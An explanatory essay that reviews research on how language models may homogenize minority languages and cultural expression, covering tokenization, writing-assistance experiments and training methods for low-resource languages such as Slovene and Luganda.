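# Countering the homogenization of minority languages and cultural expression by language models

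## What puts minority languages and cultural expression under pressure?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots, translation tools and the writing aids in word processors run on such models, and people use them to draft letters, schoolwork, speeches and stories. Most of the text the models are trained on is in a few languages, above all English, and in a few styles of those languages. This raises a worry about homogenization, a loss of differences in expression between people or groups. The worry concerns languages with few or low-status speakers, and the dialect words, forms of politeness and storytelling habits that show where a person comes from.

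Languages were declining long before chatbots existed. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) counts nearly half of the world's roughly 6,000 languages as endangered, and recalls that the printing press turned some dialects into standards and pushed others aside. She argues that language models differ from earlier tools, which stored or corrected language, because they write it. In Taiwan, surveys from 2004, 2011 and 2016 linked the decline of Hakka, a Chinese language, to television, migration out of Hakka districts and intermarriage. In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, Chang (2026) considers whether language models will also contribute to Hakka's decline. This short research note sets out with some care how that could happen, but contains no measurements of its own.

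### From raw text to an assistant

Before training a language model, developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The program that splits the text usually learns how from mostly English text, so it tends to keep English words whole and break words in other languages into pieces. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a project to build a Yiddish model, reports a Yiddish corpus of 915 million words and 5.28 billion tokens. That is nearly six tokens per word, compared with about 1.3 for the English text in the same training run. Each token takes computing time and counts toward the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, so a Yiddish text uses several times as much of both as the same text in English.

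Next, in pretraining, the model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the following one. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that followed, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. After billions of repetitions, those numbers amount to a detailed record of which words tend to appear together. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) illustrates this with the word "fjord". A model trained mostly on American web pages will probably link it to cruises and the Disney film *Frozen*, while one trained on the local newspaper of a fjord town might link it to ferries, bridges and factories.

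The mix of training text therefore matters a great deal, but outsiders know little about it. In the breakdown OpenAI published for GPT-3 (2020), a filtered crawl of the web made up 60 percent of the training mix. Another 22 percent came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, after OpenAI removed those not in English. Rettberg and Wigers found no comparable figures for OpenAI's later models.

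A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Developers therefore tune it on human preferences. People ask the model questions and grade its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they grade highly more likely. The model learns the graders' preferences in style as well as their judgments of correctness. Chang cites research in which this training produced disparities between dialects of English.

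Prediction also favours whatever is already common. Suppose that writers in the training text use one word 80 percent of the time and a regional alternative 20 percent. A system that always picks the most probable word will never use the alternative. Most assistants choose with some randomness, but usually give extra weight to the top candidates, so the alternative appears less than 20 percent of the time. Vanmassenhove and her co-workers found this kind of effect in translation systems, which disproportionately translated the English "president" as the masculine *président* when the French could equally have been *présidente*.

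### Minority language, low-resource language, variety

A language is a minority language when speakers of another language in the same society outnumber or outrank its speakers. Hakka, alongside Mandarin in Taiwan, is an example. A low-resource language has little machine-readable text or speech, regardless of how many people speak it or their standing. Kalaallisut, with about 50,000 speakers, is low-resource but hardly a minority language in Greenland, where it is the official language. A variety is any distinct form of a language, such as a dialect, a regional standard or a world English. African American English is a minority variety of English, the language with the most digital text.

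A language's number of speakers, its risk of dying out, and the amount of text and tools available for it are separate matters, though people often confuse them. Quechua has millions of speakers but remains low-resource. Finnish is well supplied with text and tools, although it has few speakers by world standards. According to *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023), even Skolt Sami, an endangered language, need not count as low-resource.

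Part of the trouble is that researchers have never agreed on what "low-resource" means. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers that use the term and found that their definitions drew on four things: political and economic conditions, the supply of people and devices, the existence of data and tools, and how much say a community has in what others build for it. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of work on Nigerian languages, puts over 90 percent of the world's 7,170 languages in the category. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) criticizes the field for applying the term to almost anything that is not English. The criticism is fair, because a developer can learn very little about what a particular language lacks from a label that fits nine languages in ten.

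Minority languages also have varieties of their own, which are easy to overlook when a table gives each language a single line. *Efficient Dialect-Aware Modeling and Conditioning for Low-Resource Taiwanese Hakka Speech Processing* (2026) lists six Hakka dialects in Taiwan, which differ in tones, sounds and vocabulary, and two official writing systems, one in Chinese characters and one in Roman letters. A total for "Hakka text" doesn't show whether the smaller dialects are included.

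### Exclusion

The simplest pressure comes from language tools that work badly. *SiniticMTError* (2025) is a collection of machine translations into several Chinese languages, with the errors marked. Neither Llama, Meta's general-purpose model, nor NLLB-200, a translation model that covers some 200 languages, produced usable Wu Chinese, the language of the Shanghai region, for the collection, even with reworked instructions. The project used a specialist model for Hokkien because no general multilingual model was known to be reliable.

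A speaker who meets such a tool can correct it, explain again, give up, or switch to a language in which it works. Chang hypothesizes that the worse a tool performs in a minority language, the more people who are able and willing to use that language will switch to the dominant one, after accounting for their proficiency, the task and their earlier preferences. They may care about Hakka as much as before but find that a question takes one attempt in Mandarin and four in Hakka. If this goes on for years, people use the language for fewer and fewer purposes, which sociolinguists have long regarded as a way for languages to decline. Chang cautions that multilingual people switch languages all the time, on purpose and with pleasure, so only the extra switching that a poor tool causes is harmful.

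There is evidence that multilingual people turn to English when they use AI. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) asked 42 students, mostly from Curaçao or Aruba, which languages they use. They most often named Papiamentu (Papiamento in Aruba) for family and friends, Dutch for university and English for AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots what they are, found that most participants whose primary language was Hindi used AI in English, while the Spanish speakers used Spanish. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so having many speakers does not by itself protect a language from this.

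But it is much less clear that bad performance is the reason. Nearly half of the multilingual writers in *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) used AI only in English, and 60 percent of that group had never tried another language. Bad answers in other languages cannot have driven that 60 percent away. Habit, AI's reputation, or having paid work in English could explain the pattern. Most respondents did agree that AI struggles with grammar and idiom outside English, so performance may well matter to some of them, but we cannot tell from the surveys how much.

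### Normalization

Even a tool that works well can remove cultural expression. When someone asks it to improve a letter, it may keep the meaning but replace a dialect word, a kinship term or an indirect request with standard phrasing. The reader can then no longer tell where the writer is from or what their relationship is. Chang expects this kind of loss even from accurate tools, so a test of accuracy will not detect it. Experiments on writers have found similar shifts, including one in which Indian participants' prose moved toward Western norms.

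Standard forms are useful, and people sometimes want them. *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) describes a system for turning proverbs in Greek regional dialects into standard Greek. Three native speakers judged a sample of the results and preferred those from GPT-4o combined with rules of word formation about 90 percent of the time. Such a system could help readers who don't know the dialect. Chang objects to standardization that nobody requested and that the tool presents as a neutral improvement. I suspect that requested and unrequested standardization are hard to tell apart in practice, since a person who types "improve this" has asked for changes, but perhaps not for the removal of her dialect words.

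When language models get better at writing a minority language, they can also make it more uniform. Hakka speakers have to use Mandarin with a tool that cannot write Hakka, but the tool does not standardize their Hakka. Once the tool improves, they need Mandarin less, but more of their Hakka passes through a system that may handle one dialect well and the other five badly.

### Feedback

Exclusion and normalization could also feed back into the models. Developers collect much of their training text from the web. If speakers switch to a dominant language, and those who still write in their own publish machine-made or machine-polished text, the next training set will contain less human writing in that language and more model output. A model trained on it would learn a narrower form of the language and reproduce it for users. Chang proposes this as a hypothesis to test, and notes that human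 correction, new recordings or policy changes could break the cycle.

Machine text is already abundant in small languages. Katz and colleagues examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a widely used web corpus, and could trace only 42.2 percent of its pages to known Yiddish sources. At least 29.8 percent appeared to be machine translation, and 21.9 percent was Hebrew mislabeled as Yiddish. EDUCAUSE Review's *The Machine-Translated Web* reported a similar finding for less common languages generally, by researchers from Amazon and UC Santa Barbara, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release. Even projects that help small languages may increase the amount of machine text. *SMOL* (2025), a set of professional translations into 115 under-represented languages, lists growth in AI-generated web text among its own risks.

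Models trained on earlier models' output can also lose quality and variety, which researchers call model collapse. In translation experiments that Vanmassenhove describes, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared under repeated training. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) found that unchecked training of this kind made the text less structurally rich but strengthened some surface features.

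Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that small languages would suffer first. Human writing online depends on money and access, whereas machine text costs almost nothing, so machine text could make up a larger share of a poorer community's online text than of a richer one's, even if the poorer community produces less of it. Such a community might even publish machine text deliberately to keep its language in the training data.

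The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2, an old model whose makers had filtered out non-English pages, to measure how predictable sentences in several languages were before and after adding generated ones. The languages did converge, but the largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, which both have plenty of text. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary, and they acknowledge that models stabilized after some generations in other studies and that few experiments cover low-resource languages. The full cycle, in which speakers switch languages, the model becomes poorer, and the poorer model in turn affects speakers, remains a hypothesis for minority languages.

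### Four countermeasures and a doubt

Researchers have developed four main countermeasures. Training for languages with little text usually means further pretraining an existing model on well-chosen material, as Katz and colleagues did with Yiddish books, forums and newspapers. Culturally grounded data ties a model's output to material from a particular culture, either through training or through documents retrieved for each request. Methods for more varied generation change the training or the choice of tokens so that the same request can produce a wider range of answers. Local defaults determine which culture or language variety the output follows when the user has not named one.

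All of these could relieve a pressure, but some could also replace it with a new one by steering people toward whatever a system treats as typical of their culture. In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, and the results suggest what this might look like. The scenery changed from country to country, with fjords for Norway and olive trees for Palestine, but in nearly every story somebody in a small town or village settles a mild problem by reviving tradition, often with a festival. In one story for Ghana, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the heroine organises a festival and teaches them the old dances.

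Those prompts named a nationality, so the researchers had asked for some national colour. An assistant might also add it unasked, putting a festival and a local dish into every story by a user in Ghana. This would help a user who was tired of getting small American towns and would have written about a festival anyway. Another user might want a story about two brothers in an Accra flat who quarrel over a phone bill. He deletes the festival the first few times, and then perhaps he stops bothering. The finished stories may look equally Ghanaian, so a reader can't tell which user the assistant helped and which it pushed without knowing what each would have written alone.

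## How much do language models homogenize what people write?

In most controlled experiments, people who write with a language model produce more similar texts than people who write alone. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, lists several early examples. Padmakumar and He found less variety among argumentative essays written with a model tuned to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that giving writers story ideas from a model improved the individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Results like these don't show a cultural effect, because writers can become more alike without adopting another culture's habits.

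### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested directly for a cultural shift in writing. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had spent their whole lives in one country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o. Whenever the writer paused, the model proposed up to ten words in grey, which the writer could accept with the tab key or ignore by typing on. The model received the topic but no instruction to favour either culture.

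Participants accepted 1,476 of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, or about 12 percent. The average acceptance rate per task, which gives less weight to tasks with long runs of ignored suggestions, was 25 percent for Indians and 19 percent for Americans. Accepted suggestions still made up 53 percent of the finished texts for Indians and 42 percent for Americans.

To measure similarity, the researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that reflects its meaning and wording. They compared texts on the same topic by cosine similarity, which treats the two lists as arrows and equals 1 when both point the same way. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, a little under half a standard deviation. Texts within each country also became more alike, by about the same amount in both countries.

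Cosine similarity doesn't show which group moved toward the other, so the researchers also compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted texts. Assistance brought the Indians' writing closer to the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' writing closer to the Indians' by 0.12. Both shifts are small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent observations when only 118 people wrote the texts.

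In a second test, which is easier to interpret, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country from the embedding. Its accuracy fell from 90.6 percent on unassisted texts to 83.5 percent on assisted ones, and from 82.9 to 60 percent on the emails alone. Since 36 of the 65 assisted writers were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55 percent, so the classifier could barely tell the assisted emails apart. The emails are few, but they don't mention cultural topics such as biryani or Christmas trees, which suggests that the change went beyond the choice of subject. Better grammar doesn't explain the change either, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

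The texts show what kind of detail went missing. One Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. An assisted text describes sweets, new clothes, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", though it also mentions lamps and fireworks. A participant writing unassisted about biryani described the Malabar style, made with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. The assisted text describes the dish's "rich flavors and spices". The researchers chose these examples and don't report how often such details disappeared.

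The evidence that people changed their subject is weaker. The model's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival always Christmas. Three Indian participants who wrote with suggestions named sushi and none who wrote without them did, but the share who chose Christmas was about the same (3 of 24 without AI, 5 of 36 with it). Each person wrote either with suggestions or without them, so no one's assisted writing can be compared with their own unassisted writing, and the three who named sushi may simply like it.

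Indian participants repeated words more than American participants did when writing without AI. Using AI made the Indian participants' vocabulary more varied, and the difference between the countries disappeared. AI can therefore make a writer's text richer while making it harder to tell from other people's.

Agarwal and colleagues also claim that the suggestions made Americans more efficient than Indians, but their evidence for this is weaker. Indians finished a task 35 percent faster with suggestions and Americans 30 percent faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The claim rests on a different measure, writing speed divided by the number of accepted suggestions, on which Americans did better. But this measure doesn't subtract people's writing speed without AI, which was already higher for the Americans. A fair conclusion is that Indians accepted more suggestions to save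 a similar amount of time. Indians also edited the suggestions they accepted slightly more often, in 63.5 percent of tasks compared with 59.4 percent for Americans.

### Polishing finished texts

People often write a draft themselves and ask a model to improve it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) studies this use. It covers over 880,000 texts from seven datasets, but models rewrote only some thousands of them. Nearly 780,000 were Reddit stories, local American news articles and abstracts of computer science papers, which the researchers tracked month by month from 2018 without altering them.

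For the main rewriting test, they took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them, with neutral requests such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and compared the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread around the average. They report that rewriting reduced the variance by 21 to 50 percent. The largest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, but the variance rose when it corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, with 87 percent scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original.

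The researchers then trained classifiers to predict writers' age, gender, personality and other traits from their original texts, and applied the classifiers to the rewritten versions. The average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, fell by about 0.06. The drop was largest for age, from 0.351 to 0.260, when random guessing would score 0.244. The classifiers also labeled writers as older, and as male, more often than before. Part of the decline may be due to the classifiers never having seen rewritten text, so classifiers trained on such text might recover some of the lost information.

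After rewriting, the links between words about the future and age, between words about friends and loyalty, and between pronouns and extraversion were no longer statistically significant. The links between negative emotion words and neuroticism, and between social words and gender, remained. But many of the links that lost significance were weak to begin with. The correlation between pronouns and extraversion barely changed, falling from 0.064 to 0.055. The link between words about the future and age shrank by more than half, so it is a better example of one that rewriting removed.

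The tracked texts offer at most weak evidence that language models homogenize writing. Variance declined after ChatGPT's release in all three collections, but in the abstracts it had been falling for years, and in the news articles the share of AI-written text did not predict the changes. The rewriting test is stronger evidence because it compares each text with its own original, but it leaves out the writer, who in practice can reject a change. None of the traits that Sourati and colleagues examined was a dialect or a culture, so the study supports the general worry about polishing but does not measure the loss of cultural markers.

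### Newer models and contrary results

GPT-4o and the three rewriting models are old by now, and nobody seems to have repeated either study on a model released in 2026. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) comes closest, with two experiments that used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Two hundred people wrote a short story, and another 400 wrote a product pitch for a camera. Half of them could use a chatbot however they liked, and most of those asked it for a complete draft at least once. The drafts were strikingly similar, with many of the stories opening with "I woke up". The participants then edited the drafts, asked for changes and added their own material. The versions they submitted were much closer to unaided writing in variety, though still less varied on most measures.

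Jo and Raghavan also offered some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for quality. The originality group kept less of the model's wording and produced more varied texts. These differences were clear for the pitches but less certain for the stories. So the amount of homogenization depends partly on what people are trying to do. Experiments may overstate it if participants have little reason to care about their text, which could be true of many online studies. In Jo and Raghavan's experiment, participants who knew AI tools better relied on them more and wrote more similar texts.

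One experiment found no homogenization. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar technical topic, such as gene editing, and allowed some of them to use AI. Graders rated those students' essays about a third of a standard deviation higher, but the essays were no more alike than the others. The Indian and American experiment also used GPT-4o, so a better model can't explain the different results. The way students used it might, since about 30 percent of those allowed to use AI didn't, and the most common use was to have it explain concepts. The topic may matter too, since students who have just read the same introduction to gene editing probably write fairly similar essays with or without AI.

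Other results also suggest that the effect depends on the stage at which writers use the model. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) had first- and second-language writers compose metaphors. The metaphors became more alike when AI helped to come up with ideas, but stayed about as varied as unaided ones when it only refined them. This seems to contradict the rewriting study, though the two may be measuring different things, since editing can leave a fresh metaphor intact while making the sentences around it more uniform. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays on six structural features and found that AI reduced variety in some and increased it in others, including the number of perspectives in an essay. The same model reduced variety in depth of argument with one prompt but increased it with a more specific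 one. A single figure for homogenization hides much of this variation across features and prompts.

### Minority languages and the choice of language

Nearly all of this evidence concerns English. The Indian participants spoke 18 languages between them, but they wrote in English, and the analysis treats India as one culture. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) looks for words associated with AI in news writing in 34 languages, and *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes a project in which 108 people from 71 regions of India, with expertise in 14 languages, marked cultural errors in stories. Neither kind of study compares what the same community writes with and without a language model's help.

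No experiment appears to have made that comparison in a minority language, and guessing the result from English would be risky. Speakers might reject most suggestions from a model that writes their language badly. Or they might accept more suggestions than English writers do, especially if they never learned to write the language at school and assume the model's wording is correct.

It is almost as unclear whether chatbots draw bilingual people toward a dominant language. *Beyond Bilingual*, the study of students in Curaçao and Aruba, observed students' behaviour as well as asking them about it. Each of the 42 students had two five-minute conversations with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick, first about university life and then about local food and traditions. English dominated both. The combined share of messages in Papiamentu or Papiamento and Spanish rose from 15 percent in the first conversation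 to 24 percent in the second, but in so small a sample the increase could be due to chance.

However, the chatbot opened every conversation in English, and people often follow the language of whoever they are talking to. According to Ara, a Catalan newspaper, a 2023 survey found that only 13 percent of people who can speak Catalan keep using it when they start a conversation in Catalan and the other person answers in Spanish. So the students may have used English because the chatbot did, and not only out of habit or because they doubted its Papiamentu. *Beyond Bilingual* recommends an experiment that varies the opening language, which could begin to separate these explanations.

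Some evidence suggests that poor handling of bilingual speech puts people off. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), participants did a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed the task when the mixing was predictable, but enjoyed it less and did worse when the mixing was random or ungrammatical, as in "la fork". The experiment didn't test whether bad mixing would make them start using only one language. Chang's hypothesis that bad tools cause extra switching has not yet been tested directly.

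### When convergence helps

Some convergence is useful. People read a text faster when its spelling, structure and phrasing are familiar, and a second-language writer may welcome a letter without mistakes. In several of the studies, the texts were better as well as more alike, and in the experiments by Jo and Raghavan, participants who aimed for originality scored somewhat lower on technical quality. The trade-off isn't inevitable, though, because the undergraduates' essays improved without becoming more alike.

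The argument works better for some kinds of writing than for others. The leave request was the most conventional of the four tasks in the Indian and American experiment, and the one in which the two groups' writing became hardest to tell apart. If both groups end up with a clear, polite email, that seems to do little harm. But a convention only helps if the reader shares it, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that a direct, informal request could offend a manager in a workplace that expects deference. The case for convergence is much weaker for the Diwali text. Replacing the worship of Laxmi with happiness and warmth brought no obvious gain in clarity, and it told readers less about how this family celebrates.

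## How can a model learn a language with little written text?

The experiments on assisted writing used models that wrote the language well. Most languages have no such model, because the usual training method needs far more text than their speakers have published. Developers have several ways to get more out of a small amount of text, but all of them have drawbacks.

### How large the shortage is

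Many language models learn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In one of its 2026 releases, English was the main language of about 40.6 percent of pages with an identifiable language. Assamese, which has about 15 million speakers in north-eastern India, was the main language of 0.0046 percent, or about one page for every 8,800 in English. These figures come from an advertising feature in Mint, an Indian newspaper, so they deserve some caution. They are plausible, though, because even Albanian, a national language in Europe, accounts for only 0.0474 percent in Common Crawl's own table for a 2025 release.

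The shares are rough. According to the notes to Common Crawl's statistics on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the program that labels the pages can identify 160 languages, and the table counts only each page's main language. Acehnese, a language of Sumatra, is not one of the 160, so pages in it get the wrong label or none. *DCAD-2000* (2025) describes a cleaned collection of web text in 2,282 languages, of which only 155 count as high- or medium-resource.

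Translated text is even scarcer. Translation systems learn mostly from sentences paired with their translations. In *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Haddow, Bawden and colleagues (2021) counted these pairs in OPUS, the largest public collection, and found about 280 million for English and French but only 35,000 for English and Fon, a West African language with around 2 million speakers. All the Fon pairs came from Jehovah's Witness publications, so a system that learned from them might be able to translate sermons but not everyday conversation.

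More text in Fon, also called Fongbe, is available paired with French, but the published total may be too high. *FFR v1.1* (2020) describes a collection of 117,029 Fon–French pairs that shrank to about 54,000 after native speakers reviewed it. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) counts about 195,000 pairs but lists this collection at its original size. If the survey used that size in its total, the total includes about 63,000 pairs that native speakers rejected.

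As with Quechua and Finnish, the amount of text often doesn't match the number of speakers. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) contrast Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but little presence online, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers but a disproportionately large presence. Haddow and colleagues found that languages with more speakers tend to have more text, but with many exceptions, mainly European languages with few speakers and plenty of text.

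Khanna and Li attribute the pattern to colonial history and to long investment in European languages, including keyboards and spell-checkers. The second explanation is convincing, since people write less in a language their devices don't support. But their claim that about 2,000 languages with millions of speakers are almost invisible online doesn't follow from their method. They counted languages above the median for strength offline and below the median for presence online, and the median language has only thousands of speakers.

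### Splitting words into tokens

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually builds its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. The method starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, so it can represent any script. It then finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size, which may be several thousand tokens or a few hundred thousand. Because the sample is usually mostly English, a common prefix in a small language may never be frequent enough to get its own token.

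This is a particular problem for Luganda, which has more than 10 million speakers in Uganda, because it packs so much into a word. *Obunaabayamba*, for example, means "that will help them". *Pearl-Chat* (Kambale and Sankara, 2026) describes a small Luganda model with its own tokenizer, built from Luganda text alone. This tokenizer split a ten-word sentence containing *obunaabayamba* into 16 tokens, compared with 31 for the tokenizer of Gemma, Google's family of open models, 32 for GPT-4o's and 34 for Llama 3's. The reduction of about half is only a rough guide because it comes from one sentence, but the Yiddish corpus points to the same problem.

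The extra tokens raise the cost and reduce how much text the model can process at once. Pearl-Chat's limit is 256 tokens, or about 160 words of Luganda with its own tokenizer but only 75 with Llama 3's.

The effect on quality is harder to measure. A model that receives a word in fragments has to learn which fragments belong together, and in a small language it has few examples to learn from. When Kambale and Sankara reduced Pearl-Chat's vocabulary from 8,192 tokens to 2,048, its accuracy on grammatical agreement fell from 98.5 to 89.4 percent. But accuracy fell even more, to 84.7 percent, when they doubled the original vocabulary. The table that stores a list of numbers for each token then took up half the model, which left less room for everything else. They don't report how many sentences they tested, so these percentages may be less precise than they look.

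### Sharing out the training

A developer who trains one model on several languages must decide how often each of them appears. If every language appears in proportion to its supply of text, the small ones hardly appear at all. A common rule makes the probability p of choosing a language proportional to its amount of text, n, raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

p ∝ n^α

Each language's share of the training is its n^α divided by the sum of n^α for all the languages. Suppose one language has 1,000 units of text and another has 1. At α = 1, the small language gets 1/1,001 of the training, or about 0.1 percent. At α = 0.3, n^α is about 7.9 for the large language and still 1 for the small one, so the small language gets about 1/8.9 of the training, or 11 percent.

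Suppose training lasts for 1,001 units of text, long enough to go through everything once at α = 1. At α = 0.3, about 112 of those units come from the small language. It has only one unit of text, so the model goes through that text about 112 times.

| α | Small language's share of training | Times its text repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 |
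| 0 | 50% | 500 |

Some repetition helps because a model doesn't learn everything from a text in one pass. But after many passes, it may memorize particular sentences instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. Its errors on the training text then keep falling, while its errors on other text level off or rise.

Memorization can also narrow what the model writes. If most of the text is scripture, someone who asks for a letter may get one that sounds like scripture, or even a verse copied whole. The model may also repeat private details from the training text. To detect memorization, developers keep some text out of training and test the model on it. They can then stop training earlier, choose a higher α, or look for more text, which the sampling rule can't provide.

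### Building on an existing model

A developer can continue pretraining an existing model in the target language instead of training a new one. Much of what the model learned from other languages remains useful, such as facts about the world and how to structure an explanation or a list. Researchers call this transfer. It should work best between related languages, because they share vocabulary and grammar, so training on either one adjusts many of the same parameters.

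The main danger of continued pretraining is forgetting. A model trained further only on text in the new language can lose some of what it learned earlier, so developers mix in some data similar to its original training data.

In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this for Slovene. Slovene has about 40 billion tokens of text, far more than Luganda or Fon, but Meta trained Llama 4 on 30 trillion. The researchers therefore considered it unfeasible to train a Slovene model from scratch. They started with the version of Gemma 3 that has 12 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and called the result GaMS3-12B.

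Vreš and colleagues kept Gemma's tokenizer, although a Slovene one might have been more efficient. Changing an existing model's vocabulary is risky because the model hasn't learned the numbers that represent the new tokens. They mention two Chinese versions of Llama that lost knowledge after their developers expanded the vocabulary without transferring such numbers from the old tokens.

The continued pretraining had three stages. The first used 12.8 billion tokens of matching English and Slovene text, some of it with paragraphs alternating between the languages, to help the model connect the two. About 90 percent of this text came from English Wikipedia, which an earlier Slovene model had translated into Slovene.

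The main stage used about 101 billion tokens. Roughly 49 percent were Slovene, and 28 percent were English, which the researchers included to prevent forgetting. Another 22 percent were Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian, which are closely related to Slovene. The Slovene text included 12.8 billion tokens from the national library, largely from old newspapers, journals and books. Many of these existed only as scans or poor digital copies, so the researchers ran them through newer text-recognition software. Other languages may also have more text on paper than online, and scanning it gives a model new text to learn from instead of more repetitions of the same text.

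The last stage used 20 billion tokens of the best material and let the model take in longer stretches of text. The three stages add up to about 134 billion tokens, slightly less than the 140 billion given in the paper's abstract.

After pretraining, Vreš and colleagues trained the model on about 196,000 examples of requests and suitable answers, a step called instruction tuning. They left out the usual training on people's ratings because they had no Slovene data on human preferences. Other models wrote or translated most of the examples. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, produced nearly 54,000, and most of the chat examples were translations of answers from Alibaba's Qwen. Early on, the Slovene model often called itself Qwen and answered English questions in Slovene. To correct this, the researchers regenerated 694 conversations and added about 20,000 English examples.

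### What the Slovene model gained and lost

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | GaMS3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions in Slovene | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 65.6% | 70.6% |
| School mathematics problems | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| English-to-Slovene requests answered in the wrong language | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| Wins in blind comparisons by Slovene users | 42.6% | 61.2% |

In the blind comparisons, users wrote a request, saw answers from two unnamed models and chose the better one. GaMS3's win rate is based on at most 95 votes, so it could easily be off by 10 percentage points. That is too imprecise to tell whether GaMS3 is better than GPT-4o, which won 59 percent. The gain over Gemma 3 12B is probably too large to be chance, even though the two models may have faced different opponents.

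Vreš and colleagues suspect that the mathematics score fell because that test puts worked examples into the prompt, and GaMS3 handles long prompts less well, but forgetting could also explain the drop. The researchers did not train a version without the English text, and they tested only answers in Slovene and translation into Slovene. So we don't know how much the English text helped, or how well the model kept its English.

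The benefit of the related languages is uncertain for the same reason, but one result is encouraging. Bielik, a model adapted for Polish, ranked higher on the Slovene tests than Gemma 3 12B, and also higher than EuroLLM and Apertus, which should support all EU languages. Polish and Slovene are both Slavic, so transfer between them may partly explain this, but Bielik also started from a different model.

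For cultural expression, the most important weakness is that GaMS3's Slovene sounds slightly more translated than that of two earlier models in the same series, even though those models were trained on only about 15 billion tokens. Vreš and colleagues attribute this to the machine-translated data used in the later stages of training. A model can learn facts and tasks from such data but also pick up the phrasing of a translation, which won't show up in a test of science questions.

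### Starting from scratch

Kambale and Sankara had about 3.3 million tokens of Luganda, roughly 12,000 times less text than exists for Slovene. About half came from the Bible. The rest was mainly Luganda sentences paired with English ones, plus 350 Wikipedia articles and 510 short dialogues. Pearl-Chat has 8.5 million parameters, around 1,400 times fewer than GaMS3, and its training took less than four minutes.

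A new model can have a tokenizer that suits the language, and one this small can run on an ordinary computer. But it starts with no knowledge of the world and no help from other languages, apart from the English in its sentence pairs. Kambale and Sankara cite a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. By that rule, a model of Pearl-Chat's size needs 170 million tokens, about 50 times what they had.

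Even so, they report a perplexity of 1.20, which would be extraordinarily good for ordinary prose. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For each of the N tokens in the text, the researcher takes the probability pᵢ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula then averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

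If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/15, its perplexity is 15, as if it were guessing among 15 equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. Pearl-Chat's perplexity of 1.20 corresponds to a probability of about 83 percent for the correct token on a typical step.

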